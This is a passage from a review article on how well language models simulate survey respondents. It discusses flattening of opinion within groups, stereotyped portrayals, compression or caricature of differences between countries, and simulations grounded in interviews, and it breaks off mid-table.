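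Before fine-tuning, the models did better for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas than for others. Whether fine-tuning made them fairer depends on the measure. The accuracy gap between the best and worst subgroups shrank from 24.0 to 17.9 percent of the best score, but the gap in error size grew from 28.0 to about 33.6 percent of the largest error.

The second result is less alarming than it sounds, because average errors fell for every combination of age and ethnicity. On a scale from 0 to 1, they ranged from 0.232 to 0.313 before fine-tuning and from 0.145 to 0.215 afterwards. The gap between the largest and smallest errors narrowed slightly, from 0.081 to 0.070. It grew as a share of the largest error, from 26 to 33 percent, only because all the errors had shrunk. Malays aged 55 to 64 still had the largest errors, and their accuracy improved less than that of almost any other group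 in the comparison.

This study doesn't test the spread of opinion within a subgroup either, because its prompt describes "a typical Singaporean" and its target is a single answer. A model with perfect accuracy would give the same answer for every Chinese Buddhist on any given question. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that this can silence minority views and suggest training on full distributions of answers instead.

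Countries whose subgroups disagree more don't generally seem harder to simulate. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) measured how far subgroups defined by the same two attributes, such as sex and age, differ from one another within each country, and found no consistent relationship between that disagreement and a model's accuracy for the country.

### Portraying a group as outsiders see it

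A simulated group's opinions can be varied and still be wrong. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested for both wrong opinions and too little variation in *Large language models that replace human participants*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. They studied 16 American identities defined by race, gender, race and gender together, age, or disability, using 3,200 human participants and four models from 2023: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama-2-Chat 7B and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored 7B. They instructed the models to "Speak from the perspective of" someone with a given identity "living in America".

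The researchers collected two sets of human answers for each identity. Members of the group spoke for themselves, and outsiders answered as they thought a member would. There were 100 responses per group from each source, mostly in free text. The questions came in four kinds:

- One asked what it is like to have the identity in American society.
- Two asked for political opinions, on topics where the groups in question differ most.
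- Three asked for judgements of a text, such as whether a message is toxic.
- Three, which only the models answered, tested how wide a range of ideas a prompt produces. One of them was about the possible harms of an app for renting other people's personalities.

The researchers used six measures of similarity to test whether a model sounded more like members or outsiders. Some compared the words or meaning of the texts, and others compared ratings of the answers on a five-point scale. Applying these measures to four models gave 24 comparisons for the first question and 48 for the two political ones. The table shows how often the model was significantly closer to the outsiders.

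| Persona | Life with the identity (of 24) | Political opinions (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 | 15 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Non-binary person | 16 | 32 |

On the political questions, the models' portrayals of women and members of Generation Z were also closer to outsiders' descriptions than to group members' own in just over half of the comparisons. When GPT-4 answered as a person with impaired vision, its response attributed that person's views on immigration to being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border.

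Wang and colleagues suggest that the cause is the training text, which rarely states who wrote it. When a text does mention an identity, the writer may well be an outsider. White people seldom bring up their own race, for example, and sighted people wrote much of the internet's text about blind people. The same could happen with a country such as Kenya if foreigners wrote most of the English texts about it, but the study didn't test this.

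The counts overstate the evidence because the six measures all use the same responses and often agree for that reason alone. In many cases, the members' and outsiders' answers also did not differ by a statistically significant amount. When the two groups barely differ, a model whose answers are closer to the outsiders' has made only a small error.

### How Wang and colleagues measured flattening

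For each group, the researchers compared the variety in a model's 100 responses with that in 100 responses from group members. They used four measures: the share of unusual words and word pairs, the average difference in meaning between two responses, the total variance in meaning, and the number of points on the five-point scale that the responses covered. All four models' responses were less varied than people's on nearly every measure and for nearly every group. Responses from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of the five points.

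The count of scale points may be skewed because people rated their own answers, whereas GPT-3.5 rated the models' answers and may have avoided extreme ratings. The measures of meaning don't have this problem, and they also show flattening. For example, when asked about being non-binary, the models repeatedly mentioned the difficulty of having one's pronouns ignored, while the human members also wrote about using two sets of pronouns and about who counts as non-binary.

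Wang and colleagues blame the basic training objective, cross-entropy, which penalises a model for giving a low probability to the word that comes next. They think this favours the most likely output over rarer ones. That explanation is doubtful, because the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the real frequencies. If 60 percent of texts continue with "yes" and 40 percent with "no", the average penalty is 0.67 for a model that matches these frequencies and 1.85 for a model that gives "yes" a probability of 99 percent.

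Later tuning is a more plausible cause, and Wang and colleagues suggest it for the two GPT models, whose answers varied especially little. Wizard Vicuna's answers also varied less than people's, even though its developers had removed moralising responses from its training data. But it had also learned from example responses, so this result doesn't settle whether tuning is the cause.

### Two faults that need different remedies

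Misportrayal means giving a simulated group the wrong opinions, and flattening means making its members disagree too little. Suppose a model gave members of group A in the earlier table the answers of group B. The variance would be exactly right at 1.44, but the mean would be off by 0.8. If the model instead had everyone in group A answer 2 or 3, in proportions that produced the right mean, the variance would be far too small.

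In one case in the study, the models' answers lacked variety without being stereotyped. When the models judged texts, their answers were no closer to the outsiders' than to the members', but they varied less than people's. Correcting a stereotype therefore won't necessarily restore disagreement, and adding variety won't make the answers less stereotyped.

To reduce misportrayal, Wang and colleagues replaced labels such as "a Black man" with names distinctive of the group, such as Darnell Pierre, since texts appear with their author's name more often than with a description of the author's identity. With names, the responses for Black men and women were often closer to what members of those groups had written, although not for Black men with Llama-2. The effect was weaker for White men and women. Lutz and colleagues' later results partly agree, since names reduced stereotyped language but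 didn't improve survey answers. Names also can't help with identities they don't reveal, such as having impaired vision.

To try to reduce flattening, the researchers raised GPT-4's temperature from 1.0 to 1.2 and 1.4. At 1.4, it produced nonsense words, which raised the share of unusual words above the human level. The responses were still less varied than people's on the other three measures, so a researcher who counted only unusual words would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

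The last remedy was to drop demographic labels. The researchers instead gave the models personality types, star signs, political leanings or short invented biographies with details such as a pet's name. For all four models, at least one of these produced as wide a range of ideas as age, race or gender did, and the biographies usually produced the widest. This also avoids responses such as GPT-4's "Hey girl!" when it played a Black woman. But the researchers didn't compare these responses with people's, and the added variety may not make a country's simulated respondents any more like its real ones. The remedy is therefore suitable for brainstorming but not for estimating opinion.

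### When a small persona effect is correct

A weak persona effect is not always a failure, because demographics often predict people's answers only weakly too, as Hu and Collier's regressions show. In Singapore, all the subgroups had the same most common answer on 49 of the 214 questions, so a model that ignored the persona on those questions would be right. If it gave very different answers for old and young people, it might look more responsive but would be wrong.

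The profiles in the American study by Taday Morocho and colleagues may not have helped because the eight attributes predict little about how people answer the 31 questions. The paper doesn't report how much of the variance in human answers the attributes explain, so it can't show whether the models ignored useful information or had none to use. A regression on the human data would have measured this in minutes, before the simulation began.

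Even when small persona effects are realistic, flattening is still a fault. If religion explains 10 percent of the variance, the other 90 percent is disagreement among people of the same religion, and a faithful simulation has to include it. Researchers should report the variance between and within groups separately. The invented simulations below are of the population with two religious groups.

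| Source of answers | Between groups | Within groups | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveyed people | 0.16 | 1.44 | |
| Simulation 1 | 0.15 | 0.05 | Right group difference, severe flattening |
| Simulation 2 | 0.00 | 1.60 | Right total, but the persona has no effect |
| Simulation 3 | 0.80 | 0.80 | Right total, but the groups differ too much |

Simulations 2 and 3 would both pass a test of the total variance, but a whole synthetic sample needs other tests too. In simulation 1, religion explains 75 percent of the variance, against 10 percent among real people. Religion looks decisive only because the disagreement within each group has nearly vanished; the model hasn't exaggerated the difference between the groups. A researcher who reported R² alone would therefore mistake flattening for a strong effect of religion. Researchers can adjust the spread with human data, but only if they know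 whether the variance between groups or within them is wrong.

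## Checking whether differences between countries are exaggerated or understated

Simulated people from different countries can differ less than real people do, which is called between-country compression, or more than real people do, which is called caricature. Researchers have to compare countries to detect either fault. Some papers also call compression "flattening", but it is different from the within-country flattening described above. Two studies from September 2026 seem to conflict on which fault is typical. One found caricature with plain country prompts, and the other found compression in every model it tested.

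### Caricature before human yardsticks

Early work measured caricature without human data. In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) had GPT-4 write forum comments and interview answers as members of 14 groups, such as women, Hispanic people and conservatives. They call a simulation a caricature if a program can tell its texts from those of an unspecified "person" (individuation) and the texts emphasize the group's defining traits at the expense of the topic (exaggeration). For example, when GPT-4 commented on computers and electronics as a nonbinary person, it wrote mainly about identity, but as a "person" it wrote about the topic.

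To score exaggeration, the researchers placed texts on an axis that runs from words typical of the topic to words typical of the group. They then calculated

exaggeration = (S − D) / (G − D)

where S is the average position of the group's texts on the topic, D is that of the "person" texts on the topic, and G is that of the texts GPT-4 writes for the group when it has no topic. At 0, the simulated group stays on topic as much as anyone. At 1, it writes about health, say, just as it writes about nothing in particular.

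The formula is the same as the progress measure for country prompts, except that it uses GPT-4's picture of the group instead of human answers. A high score therefore doesn't show that real members of the group would have written something different. Scores were highest for the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas in the forum comments, and for broad topics such as health. The study included no nationalities, and GPT-4 is long out of date. Researchers who study countries still use the word, but they need human data because they are testing whether simulated groups differ from each other more than real ones do.

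### Country-only prompts and detailed personas

Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, provide such a comparison. For each survey item, they average the countries' answer distributions, giving every country equal weight. They then measure how far each country is from this average and take the mean over all items and countries:

CD = mean of JSD(country's distribution, cross-country average)

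CDP = CD of the simulated countries / CD of the surveyed countries

CD stands for cultural divergence and CDP for cultural divergence preservation. A CDP of 100 percent means that the simulated countries diverge as much as the real ones. Lower values mean that the differences are understated (compression), and higher values mean that they are exaggerated (caricature).

The researchers tested four open models: Gemma-3-4B, Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.5-27B and the much older Llama-2-13B. They used six items from the World Values Survey, on respect for authority, happiness, trust, abortion, petitions and national pride, with human data from Argentina, Australia, Germany, India, Kenya and the United States. They also used 50 items from a personality questionnaire, with human data from only Argentina, Australia and India.

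For each country and each of three kinds of description, the models answered as 300 simulated respondents. One kind was the country prompt of Tao and colleagues. Another was a short character profile that a model expanded from a one-line persona. The third and most detailed listed about two dozen attributes, including education, religion and exercise habits. The table gives the results for all models and both questionnaires, and then for Qwen3.5-27B on the values items.

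| Description | CDP, all results | CDP, Qwen3.5-27B | Distance from human answers (JSD), Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country only | 184–501% | 439% | 0.247 |
| Short profile | 44–99% | 61% | 0.123 |
| Detailed persona | 14–59% | 27% | 0.085 |

The detailed personas came closest to the human answers but lost most of the differences between countries. This is possible because the real differences were small compared with the models' other errors. The surveyed countries had a CD of 0.022 on the values items, while the typical distance between a model's answers and the human ones was 0.235. A simulation that gave all six countries the cross-country average as their answers would be only 0.022 from the human data, closer than every real run in the study. A study that reports only each country's distance from its survey data can therefore miss a complete loss of differences between countries.

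The strong compression with detailed personas may be partly due to how the researchers built them. They drew religion, income, political leaning and other attributes from the same list for every country, so a simulated German was as likely as a simulated Kenyan to be devout or poor. Real Germans and Kenyans differ in these respects, which accounts for some of the gap between their countries' answers. Chae and colleagues acknowledge this. Sampling attributes from each country's census might produce less compression.

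They also point out that CDP measures only the size of the divergence. If a model swapped the answers of India and Australia, its CDP would still be 100 percent. JSD also ignores the order of the answer options, so CDP can't show which side of the average a country is on. They suggest adding a check on direction, such as a correlation between the simulated and human country rankings. The results are also limited to small and medium-sized models and English prompts, and three countries are very few for the personality items. A study with other countries, items or answer scales needs a new human baseline.

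### Everyday norms in 90 societies

Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, tested much stronger models on many more countries. Their human data come from the Global Study of Everyday Norms, in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate a behaviour is in a given situation, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Combining 15 behaviours with 10 situations gave 150 scenarios, such as arguing at a party. The prompt framed the task as prediction, asking the model to imagine that people from a named society had rated the scenario and to estimate their average rating.

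The researchers measured the size of the differences separately from their pattern. They divided the standard deviation of the model's estimates across societies by that of the survey averages, so a ratio of 1 means the differences are equally large. To compare the patterns, they correlated the estimates with the survey averages across societies. They calculated both measures for each scenario and averaged the results.

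| Model | Size of differences | Correlation across societies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 |

In all four models' answers, the societies differed less than half as much as they do in the survey. Eriksson and colleagues found this with GPT-5, then publicly registered the prediction before testing the other three models, so they didn't pick out the pattern afterwards. Sampling error in the survey explains little of the gap. After a correction for this error, the differences in the models' answers were still only 0.47 to 0.54 times as large as those in the survey. A correction that also allowed for inconsistency between the models' repeated answers raised the correlations to between 0.26 and 0.40.

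How much of a real difference a model reproduces depends on both the size and the pattern of its predicted differences. Multiplying the two numbers in each row gives roughly 0.10 to 0.16. If people in some society rate a behaviour one point higher than the world average, the models' estimate for that society is only about a tenth to a sixth of a point higher. This figure is rough because both numbers vary between scenarios. Doubling every predicted difference would not repair the estimates, because much of the predicted variation does not match the real pattern.

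Within a society, the models spread their ratings of different scenarios more widely than the respondents did, so narrow use of the scale doesn't simply explain why they understated differences between countries. The differences also remained too small when the researchers used a scale from 0 to 100 or asked directly how appropriate the behaviour is. Prompts in the local survey language removed between 22 and 69 percent of the shortfall, depending on the model, but the extra variation matched the real differences better in only two of the four models. Respondents in Algeria and Saudi Arabia had answered the same Arabic questionnaire, and no model reproduced the difference between the two countries in either English or Arabic.

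Accuracy depended heavily on the behaviour. For GPT-5, the correlation was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The models generally did better on behaviours that respondents considered vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that this is because people write more explicitly about cultural differences in such behaviours, but the explanation is tentative because the study covered only 15 behaviours. A study limited to sexual morality would greatly overstate a model's knowledge of norms.

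The human samples are a weakness because they are not nationally representative and 70 percent of the respondents were students. However, on belief in God and two other values, societies ranked in much the same order in these samples as in representative surveys (correlations of 0.73 to 0.85). Asking GPT-5 about university students instead of people in general also barely improved its correlation with the students' own ratings, from 0.28 to 0.30.

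### The default as the model's own picture of America

Eriksson and colleagues also asked the models for ratings without naming a society, and compared these default answers with each model's estimates for the 90 named societies. The estimates for the United States were the closest match in three of the four models and the second closest in the fourth. When they compared the same default answers with the survey data, Americans ranked only between 4th and 24th in closeness, depending on the model.

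For the United States, the model's default (D) is close to its own estimate (F) but not especially close to the human data (H). A default may therefore be American in the sense that it matches the model's idea of America, without matching the views of the Americans surveyed. Part of the gap may come from general strictness, since all four models rated behaviour as less acceptable than respondents did, by 0.19 to 0.64 points on average. An error of this kind shifts D and F together, so they stay close to each other but move away from H. Studies that compare a default only with human data can't detect its resemblance to the model's own estimate.

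### How both results can be right

The compression that Chae and colleagues found with detailed personas agrees with the results from the 90 societies, although the percentages are on different scales. In a controlled test on human data, they moved every country's distribution 40 percent of the way toward the cross-country average. The differences in mean answers shrank to 60 percent of their real size, but CDP fell to 34 percent. When they moved the distributions 60 percent of the way, the differences shrank to 40 percent and CDP fell to 15 percent. If the models in the norms study shrank the real differences in the same way, their size ratios of 0.43 to 0.49 would correspond to a CDP of about 20 percent.

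The country-only prompts' CDP of 184 to 501 percent can be consistent with those results, though this is less obvious because a CDP that high looks like the opposite of compression. An invented example shows how. On a scale from 1 to 10, people in country A are spread evenly over the answers 3 to 7, and people in country B over 5 to 9. Each of the four models below simulates both countries.

| Source | Country A | Country B | B's mean minus A's | CD | CDP |
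|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveyed people | 3 to 7, evenly | 5 to 9, evenly | 2 | 0.125 | 100% |
| Model 1 | Always 5 | Always 6 | 1 | 0.311 | 250% |
| Model 2 | Halfway to the average | Halfway to the average | 1 | 0.020 | 16% |
| Model 3 | Always 6 | Always 5 | −1 | 0.311 | 250% |
| Model 4 | Always 5 | Always 9 | 4 | 0.311 | 250% |

Model 1 halves the gap between the countries' means, which counts as compression by the measure used for the 90 societies. By the JSD-based measure, the same answers are a caricature, with two and a half times the human divergence. This is because Model 1's answers for the two countries don't overlap at all, whereas the real countries share 60 percent of their answers, since many people in both choose 5, 6 or 7. JSD also doesn't account for 5 and 6 being adjacent. Model 2 mixes each country's real distribution half and half with the average of both. This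 also halves the gap in means but keeps the spread within each country, and Model 2's CDP is only 16 percent.

Both of Chae and colleagues' patterns can therefore occur when the means are equally compressed. Models 1 and 2 differ in how much answers vary within each country. When a model gives nearly the same answer for everyone in a country, even a one-step difference between countries counts as a complete separation.

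Suppose a model gave the same answer for all of a country's simulated respondents on each of the six values items, and the answers for all six countries matched on five of those items. If only one country differed on the sixth item, even slightly, CDP would be 139 percent. A bare country prompt makes such repetition likely because all 300 simulated respondents get the same prompt, so their answers differ only by chance.

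Model 1 is an extreme case. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) gave models individual personas based on real respondents' values. Without training on survey data, ten tuned models kept 58 to 87 percent of the human standard deviation within countries. Losing less spread would inflate CDP less. The illustration shows that the results can be compatible, but it doesn't show that lost spread explains all of the caricature Chae and colleagues found. Their published results don't separate the two influences.

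The studies also differ in other ways that could affect the outcome:

| | Chae and colleagues | Eriksson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Answer as one person (role play) | Estimate a society's average (prediction) |
| Form of the answer | A whole number | Up to two decimals |
| Human quantity | Distribution of answers | Mean rating |
| Subject | Values and personality | Appropriateness of everyday behaviour |
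| Countries | Six, and three for personality | 90 |
| Models | Four open models with up to 27 billion parameters | Four leading commercial models |

The answer format can exaggerate differences between countries. Suppose a model's best estimates are 5.4 for one country and 5.6 for another. If it may use decimals, it can report this difference of 0.2. If it must round to the nearest whole number, it answers 5 and 6, and the difference becomes five times as large.

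A researcher can use one set of simulated answers to calculate the ratio of the standard deviations between country means, the CDP and the correlation across countries. A low ratio with a high CDP, as in Model 1, indicates that the country means are too close together and that each country has lost its internal disagreement. If both are high, as in Model 4, the model does exaggerate the difference between countries. Only a signed measure such as the correlation detects the error in Model 3, which reverses the order of the countries.

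### Majority answers can compress and exaggerate

The results of an older study with nationality personas show both exaggerated and understated differences. In *Exploring Changes in Nation Perception with Nationality-Assigned Personas in LLMs*, Kamruzzaman and Kim (2024) gave GPT-4o and three open models questions that Pew and Gallup, another American polling organisation, had asked in 2023. The models played people from ten countries and said whether their opinion of the United States was favourable. They also played an American and judged ten other countries. The table shows some of the shares of favourable answers, averaged over the four models.

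| Who judges whom | Surveyed people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Poles on the United States | 93% | 100% |
| Japanese on the United States | 73% | 100% |
| French on the United States | 52% | 86% |
| Hungarians on the United States | 44% | 100% |
| Americans on Canada | 88% | 100% |
| Americans on Mexico | 59% | 100% |
| Americans on Iraq | 17% | 0% |
| Americans on Russia | 9% | 1% |

The difference between Poles and Hungarians shrank from 49 points to almost nothing, while the difference between Americans' opinions of Mexico and Iraq grew from 42 points to 100.

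Nearly all of this could be explained by a model giving the majority's answer every time. Such a model would produce the same result for human figures of 52 and 93 percent, and opposite results for 59 and 17 percent. In 19 of the 20 comparisons, the simulated answers were on the same side of 50 percent as the human ones, with Hungary the only exception. A study can therefore find compression or caricature depending on whether the majorities in its countries happen to agree. These are 2024 models, but the same thing would happen with any model that favours a single answer.

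### Where national stereotypes show

In their main experiment, Kamruzzaman and Kim assigned models 193 nationality personas, gave them adjectives and asked which nation came to mind. GPT-4o, playing an American, answered "brutal and sluggish" with Russia. Across personas, the models linked Western European countries with positive words more often than they did Eastern European countries. They usually favoured the persona's own country and were often negative about its rivals. With the Russian persona, for instance, they were most negative about Ukraine, and with the Indian persona, about Pakistan. The question forces a model to generalise by naming one nation for every insult, so the answers show its associations better than they predict what it would say unprompted.

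In *The Hidden Bias*, Löhr, Yuan and Färber (2026) tested eight models for political stereotypes using the Political Compass Test, which Helwe and colleagues also used. They define a political stereotype as the shift from a model's default score. The stereotype is explicit when the prompt names a persona, such as "person from Canada" or "French speaking person", and implicit when only the language of the test changes.

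On a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right), naming the United States moved GPT-4.1 mini 0.19 to the right on economic questions. It also moved the model 0.14 toward the authoritarian end of the social scale. Naming Canada often had the opposite effect. Implicit cues, such as the language of the test, frequently caused larger shifts than explicit ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed when it played a French-speaking person, but it moved 0.24 to the right and 0.22 toward authoritarian positions when the test was in French.

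Like the earlier results from this test, these shifts measure steerability, not accuracy. GPT-4.1 mini started at −0.83 on the economic scale, so its simulated American was still far to the left, at about −0.63. A comparison with real Americans might show that the shift was too small. Llama 4, which Löhr and colleagues count among the models with few stereotypes, had exactly the same economic score for simulated people from Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia. If real people in these countries differ on this scale, Llama 4's scores compress those differences completely.

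An implicit shift is even harder to interpret, because a model that answers in French may not be portraying French people. All six countries in the study were also English-speaking or, like South Africa, partly English-speaking, and the test isn't a validated survey.

Models also attribute different emotions to different nationalities. *From Anger to Joy* (Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur and colleagues, 2025) asked four small models what a person from each of 110 countries would mainly feel in situations that real people had described. Although the situations were the same for every country, the models named shame more often for personas from Asia and the Pacific, fear and joy for Africans, and embarrassment for Western Europeans.

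The reasons the models gave were often more stereotyped than the emotions they chose. For a heated discussion with a spouse about a new house, Llama 3.2 chose shame for a Chinese person and cited Confucian values. For an Indian person it chose frustration and wrote that such discussions are common in India because of family expectations. For an American it chose anxiety and gave an explanation about the relationship, without mentioning American culture.

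### A stereotype or an accurate average

How stereotypical an answer sounds doesn't show whether it accurately describes a country's average. Of the portrayals described earlier, the one of Egyptians as very religious matched the survey, but the one of Russians as disapproving of sex outside marriage was greatly exaggerated.

People's beliefs about national character also can't settle whether a model exaggerates or understates differences between countries. *National character does not reflect mean personality trait levels in 49 cultures*, a study cited in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026), states its conclusion in its title. A model that learned widely shared beliefs about nations from its training text could reproduce them accurately and still be wrong about the average person.

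A researcher can check a simulated difference between two countries separately for three errors. The difference may run in the wrong direction, which makes the portrayal false even if it is familiar. It may run in the right direction but be too large, which is caricature. Or the model may get a country's average right but apply it to everyone there, which is within-country flattening. For example, it may make every simulated Indian devout because most real Indians are.

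The emotion study shows why the human data must suit the claim. Kamruzzaman and colleagues compared the models' answers with those of the people from 16 countries who had supplied the situations. Accuracy for joy was at least 0.85 in every country, but accuracy for shame ranged from 0.20 in Australia and the United States to 0.65 in Malawi. A high figure for one emotion may reflect overuse, because a model that always answered "shame" would be right about every shameful situation. The dataset's creators wanted to cover all seven emotions, so they included almost the same number of situations for each. The dataset therefore can't show whether people in some countries feel shame more often, so it can't settle whether the models' more frequent "shame" answers for Asian personas reflect a stereotype or an accurate average.

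### When the survey understates a difference

A mismatch can also come from the human answers. In 2002, the psychologist Steven Heine and colleagues described the reference-group effect, in which people rate themselves by comparison with those around them. Suppose people in one country usually arrive two minutes late and people in another twelve minutes late. When a survey asks how punctual they are, both groups compare themselves with their neighbours and average 3 out of 5. A model that has learned from texts comparing the two countries might answer 4 for the first and 2 for the second. Compared with the survey, the model would seem to exaggerate the difference between the countries, even though they do differ.

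The effect should matter most for vague self-ratings, such as the personality item "I like order" that Chae and colleagues used, and less for facts, such as whether someone has signed a petition. With country-only prompts, CDP was higher for personality than for values in three of the four models. This fits the prediction, but it is weak evidence because the two questionnaires covered different countries and used different scales. The effect also cannot explain why the same models fell far below 100 percent with detailed personas. Chae and colleagues mention that translation, response styles and the make-up of the samples also influence the differences between surveyed countries.

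If respondents in the norms study judged behaviour partly by local standards of what counts as extreme, the real differences between societies would be larger than the survey measured, and the models would understate them by even more.

A researcher who wants to predict survey results has to match the survey, including any reference-group effect. One who wants to know whether a model describes a country inaccurately needs questions with a fixed standard, such as how often people do something. Researchers can also ask respondents in every country to rate the same fictional person as well as themselves, which shows how each group uses the scale. If the model seems to exaggerate differences between countries on self-ratings but not with these methods, the self-ratings were probably at fault, but if the differences still look exaggerated, the model is exaggerating them.

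## Judging whether models can stand in for survey respondents

Every check described so far compares a model with an existing survey. Researchers who substitute synthetic respondents for people skip the survey, so they have to trust answers they can't check. How risky this is depends on what they want to learn. A model that is good enough for testing a questionnaire may be useless for finding out how one opinion relates to another.

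### Algorithmic fidelity and American elections

The idea of silicon sampling comes from Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*. They argued that GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, contained many different human viewpoints and that a suitable prompt could bring out any one of them. Researchers could use such a model, they proposed, if it had "algorithmic fidelity", meaning that the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background in its output match those in human groups. They set four criteria:

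- People can't tell the model's responses from human ones.
- Readers can infer the simulated person's background from a response.
- A response follows naturally from the prompt in form, tone and content.
- Ideas, background and behaviour are related to one another as they are in human data.

Argyle and colleagues ask for repeated support from several data sources, measures and groups, but they set no numerical thresholds, so each researcher has to decide how much fidelity is enough.

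The people who write on the internet are not a representative sample of any country. To correct for this, the researchers gave GPT-3 a first-person backstory for each participant in a real survey. If V is a vote and B a backstory, the estimate for the population is

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B)

where P(B) is the share of the survey's participants with that backstory and P(V | B) is the model's probability of the vote. This corrects the mix of people but not the model's errors about them. If GPT-3 is wrong about how churchgoing Texans vote, simulating the right number of churchgoing Texans doesn't help.

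In one test, GPT-3 and Americans each wrote four words to describe Democrats or Republicans. Almost 2,900 evaluators judged 61.7 percent of the human lists and 61.2 percent of GPT-3's lists to be written by humans. They correctly identified the writer's party for 60.1 percent of the human lists and 52.8 percent of GPT-3's. Random guessing would have been right a third of the time.

Another test covered three presidential elections, with backstories from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running survey of voters.

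| Election | Republican vote, survey | Republican vote, GPT-3 | Same vote, everyone | Same vote, strong partisans | Same vote, pure independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 40.4% | 39.1% | 85% | 97% | 59% |
| 2016 | 47.7% | 43.2% | 87% | 97% | 62% |
| 2020 | 41.2% | 47.2% | 89% | 97% | 53% |

The agreement is high, but the backstories stated each person's party and ideology, and for most people party was enough to predict the vote. Among independents, GPT-3 did little better than chance, although Argyle and colleagues note that political scientists also find this group hard to predict. The hardest test is 2020, because GPT-3's training text ended in 2019. That year had the highest agreement on individual votes but also the largest error in the average, six percentage points, so success on one measure doesn't guarantee success on the other.

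In the hardest test, GPT-3 got a person's real answers to eleven questions and predicted the twelfth. The associations between the predicted answers and the other eleven were about as strong as in the human data. Argyle and colleagues concluded that researchers of American politics could use silicon samples to try out question wordings, choose measures and plan analyses before paying for human data. They also suggested that such models could be useful "in the absence of human data", the claim that later work has mostly disputed.

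### Simulations built from interviews

A demographic backstory leaves out most of what makes people differ. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, gave models much more information about each person. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and views. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, which tracks American attitudes, completed a personality questionnaire, played economic games for real money, and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

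The researchers first simulated these people with GPT-4o and have since repeated the work with Claude Opus 5.5. The next table shows how often each method matched the person's own answers to the General Social Survey.

| Method | Same answer |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% |
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Opus 5.5 with demographics | 60.4% |
| Opus 5.5 with the interview | 69.4% |
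| Opus 5.5 with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

The last row matters because people don't always repeat their own answers, so no simulation can be expected to match them every time. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites the original result as simulations predicting people's answers 85 percent as well as the people's own earlier answers did. That is less impressive than it sounds, because giving everyone the most common answer in the new data already scores 75 percent on the same scale (59.3 / 79.5).

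A stricter scale sets 0 at the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer and 1 at the consistency with which people repeat their own answers. A frontier model given a person's age, race, gender and politics scores 0.05, barely better than that guess. It scores 0.50 when given a two-hour interview instead, and 0.67 when given both the interview and survey answers. A much shorter interview may be enough, since accuracy fell only to 67.1 percent when the researchers removed four fifths of each transcript.

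The economic games were an exception. Every version of the simulation, including those that used the interviews, did about as well as predicting the average choice for everyone. The simulated players chose what earned the most money more often than people do.

Each simulation starts with a real person, whom the researchers paid 60 dollars, so the method still needs human respondents. Its advantage is that a researcher can later ask the simulation new questions. These simulations differ greatly from a prompt that consists only of "You are a person from Kenya", and their success is not evidence that such prompts work. All the interviews were in English and took place in the United States. Three of the researchers have founded a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, though they state that their findings don't establish that simulated answers can or should replace human ones.

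### The argument for starting now

Anthis and colleagues defend the method more broadly. They accept that current simulations have five problems: too little diversity, bias in portraying particular groups, sycophancy (answers that please the user), "alienness" (humanlike results from processes unlike human thought) and poor generalisation to new situations. They think all five can be solved with richer prompts, further training on social science data, and repeated testing as models improve.

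Their best evidence comes from experiments rather than opinion surveys. Hewitt and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 predict the average effects in 70 experiments on representative American samples. GPT-4 scored 91 percent on a correlation measure adjusted for measurement error, and ordinary people scored 84 percent. Experts' forecasts, where available, were about as good as GPT-4's. Many of the results were therefore easy to predict. Researchers would most want a simulation for the results that people found difficult to predict, but Anthis and colleagues point out that the study doesn't report how GPT-4 did on those.

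Language models can behave very differently from people, as a simple game shows. Two players each ask for 11 to 20 points and get that amount. A player who asks for exactly one point less than the other gets 20 extra points. In a study by Gao and colleagues, language models almost always asked for 19 or 20, while people's requests varied widely around a median of 17.

Anthis and colleagues also remind critics that human data have faults. Some people refuse to take part, others give answers that make them look good, and many researchers can't afford a large sample. These faults are real, but they favour simulation less than they seem to, because the data that researchers use to train and test simulations come from the same imperfect surveys, as Anthis and colleagues themselves observe about answers meant to look good. They conclude that simulations are ready for pilot and exploratory studies,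 where a false lead does little harm, but that full studies without human participants have to wait for better evidence.

### Right averages and wrong relationships

*Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2024), an early cautionary study, tested demographic personas against the ANES. Park and colleagues cite it for finding that simulated answers have averages that are too high or too low, too little variance, and overly strong correlations between different questions. Anthis and colleagues cite it as evidence that small changes in a prompt can greatly change simulated answers.

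Bisbee and colleagues also compared regression coefficients from synthetic and human data. A regression coefficient shows how much one variable changes with another, for example how much warmer people feel toward a party for each step to the right in ideology. Researchers often run surveys to measure such relationships, and correct averages don't show whether synthetic data reproduces them.

Those models are out of date, but the newer ones have much the same faults. Park and colleagues measured them in Opus 5.5:

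| Measure | Demographics only | Interview and survey answers | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
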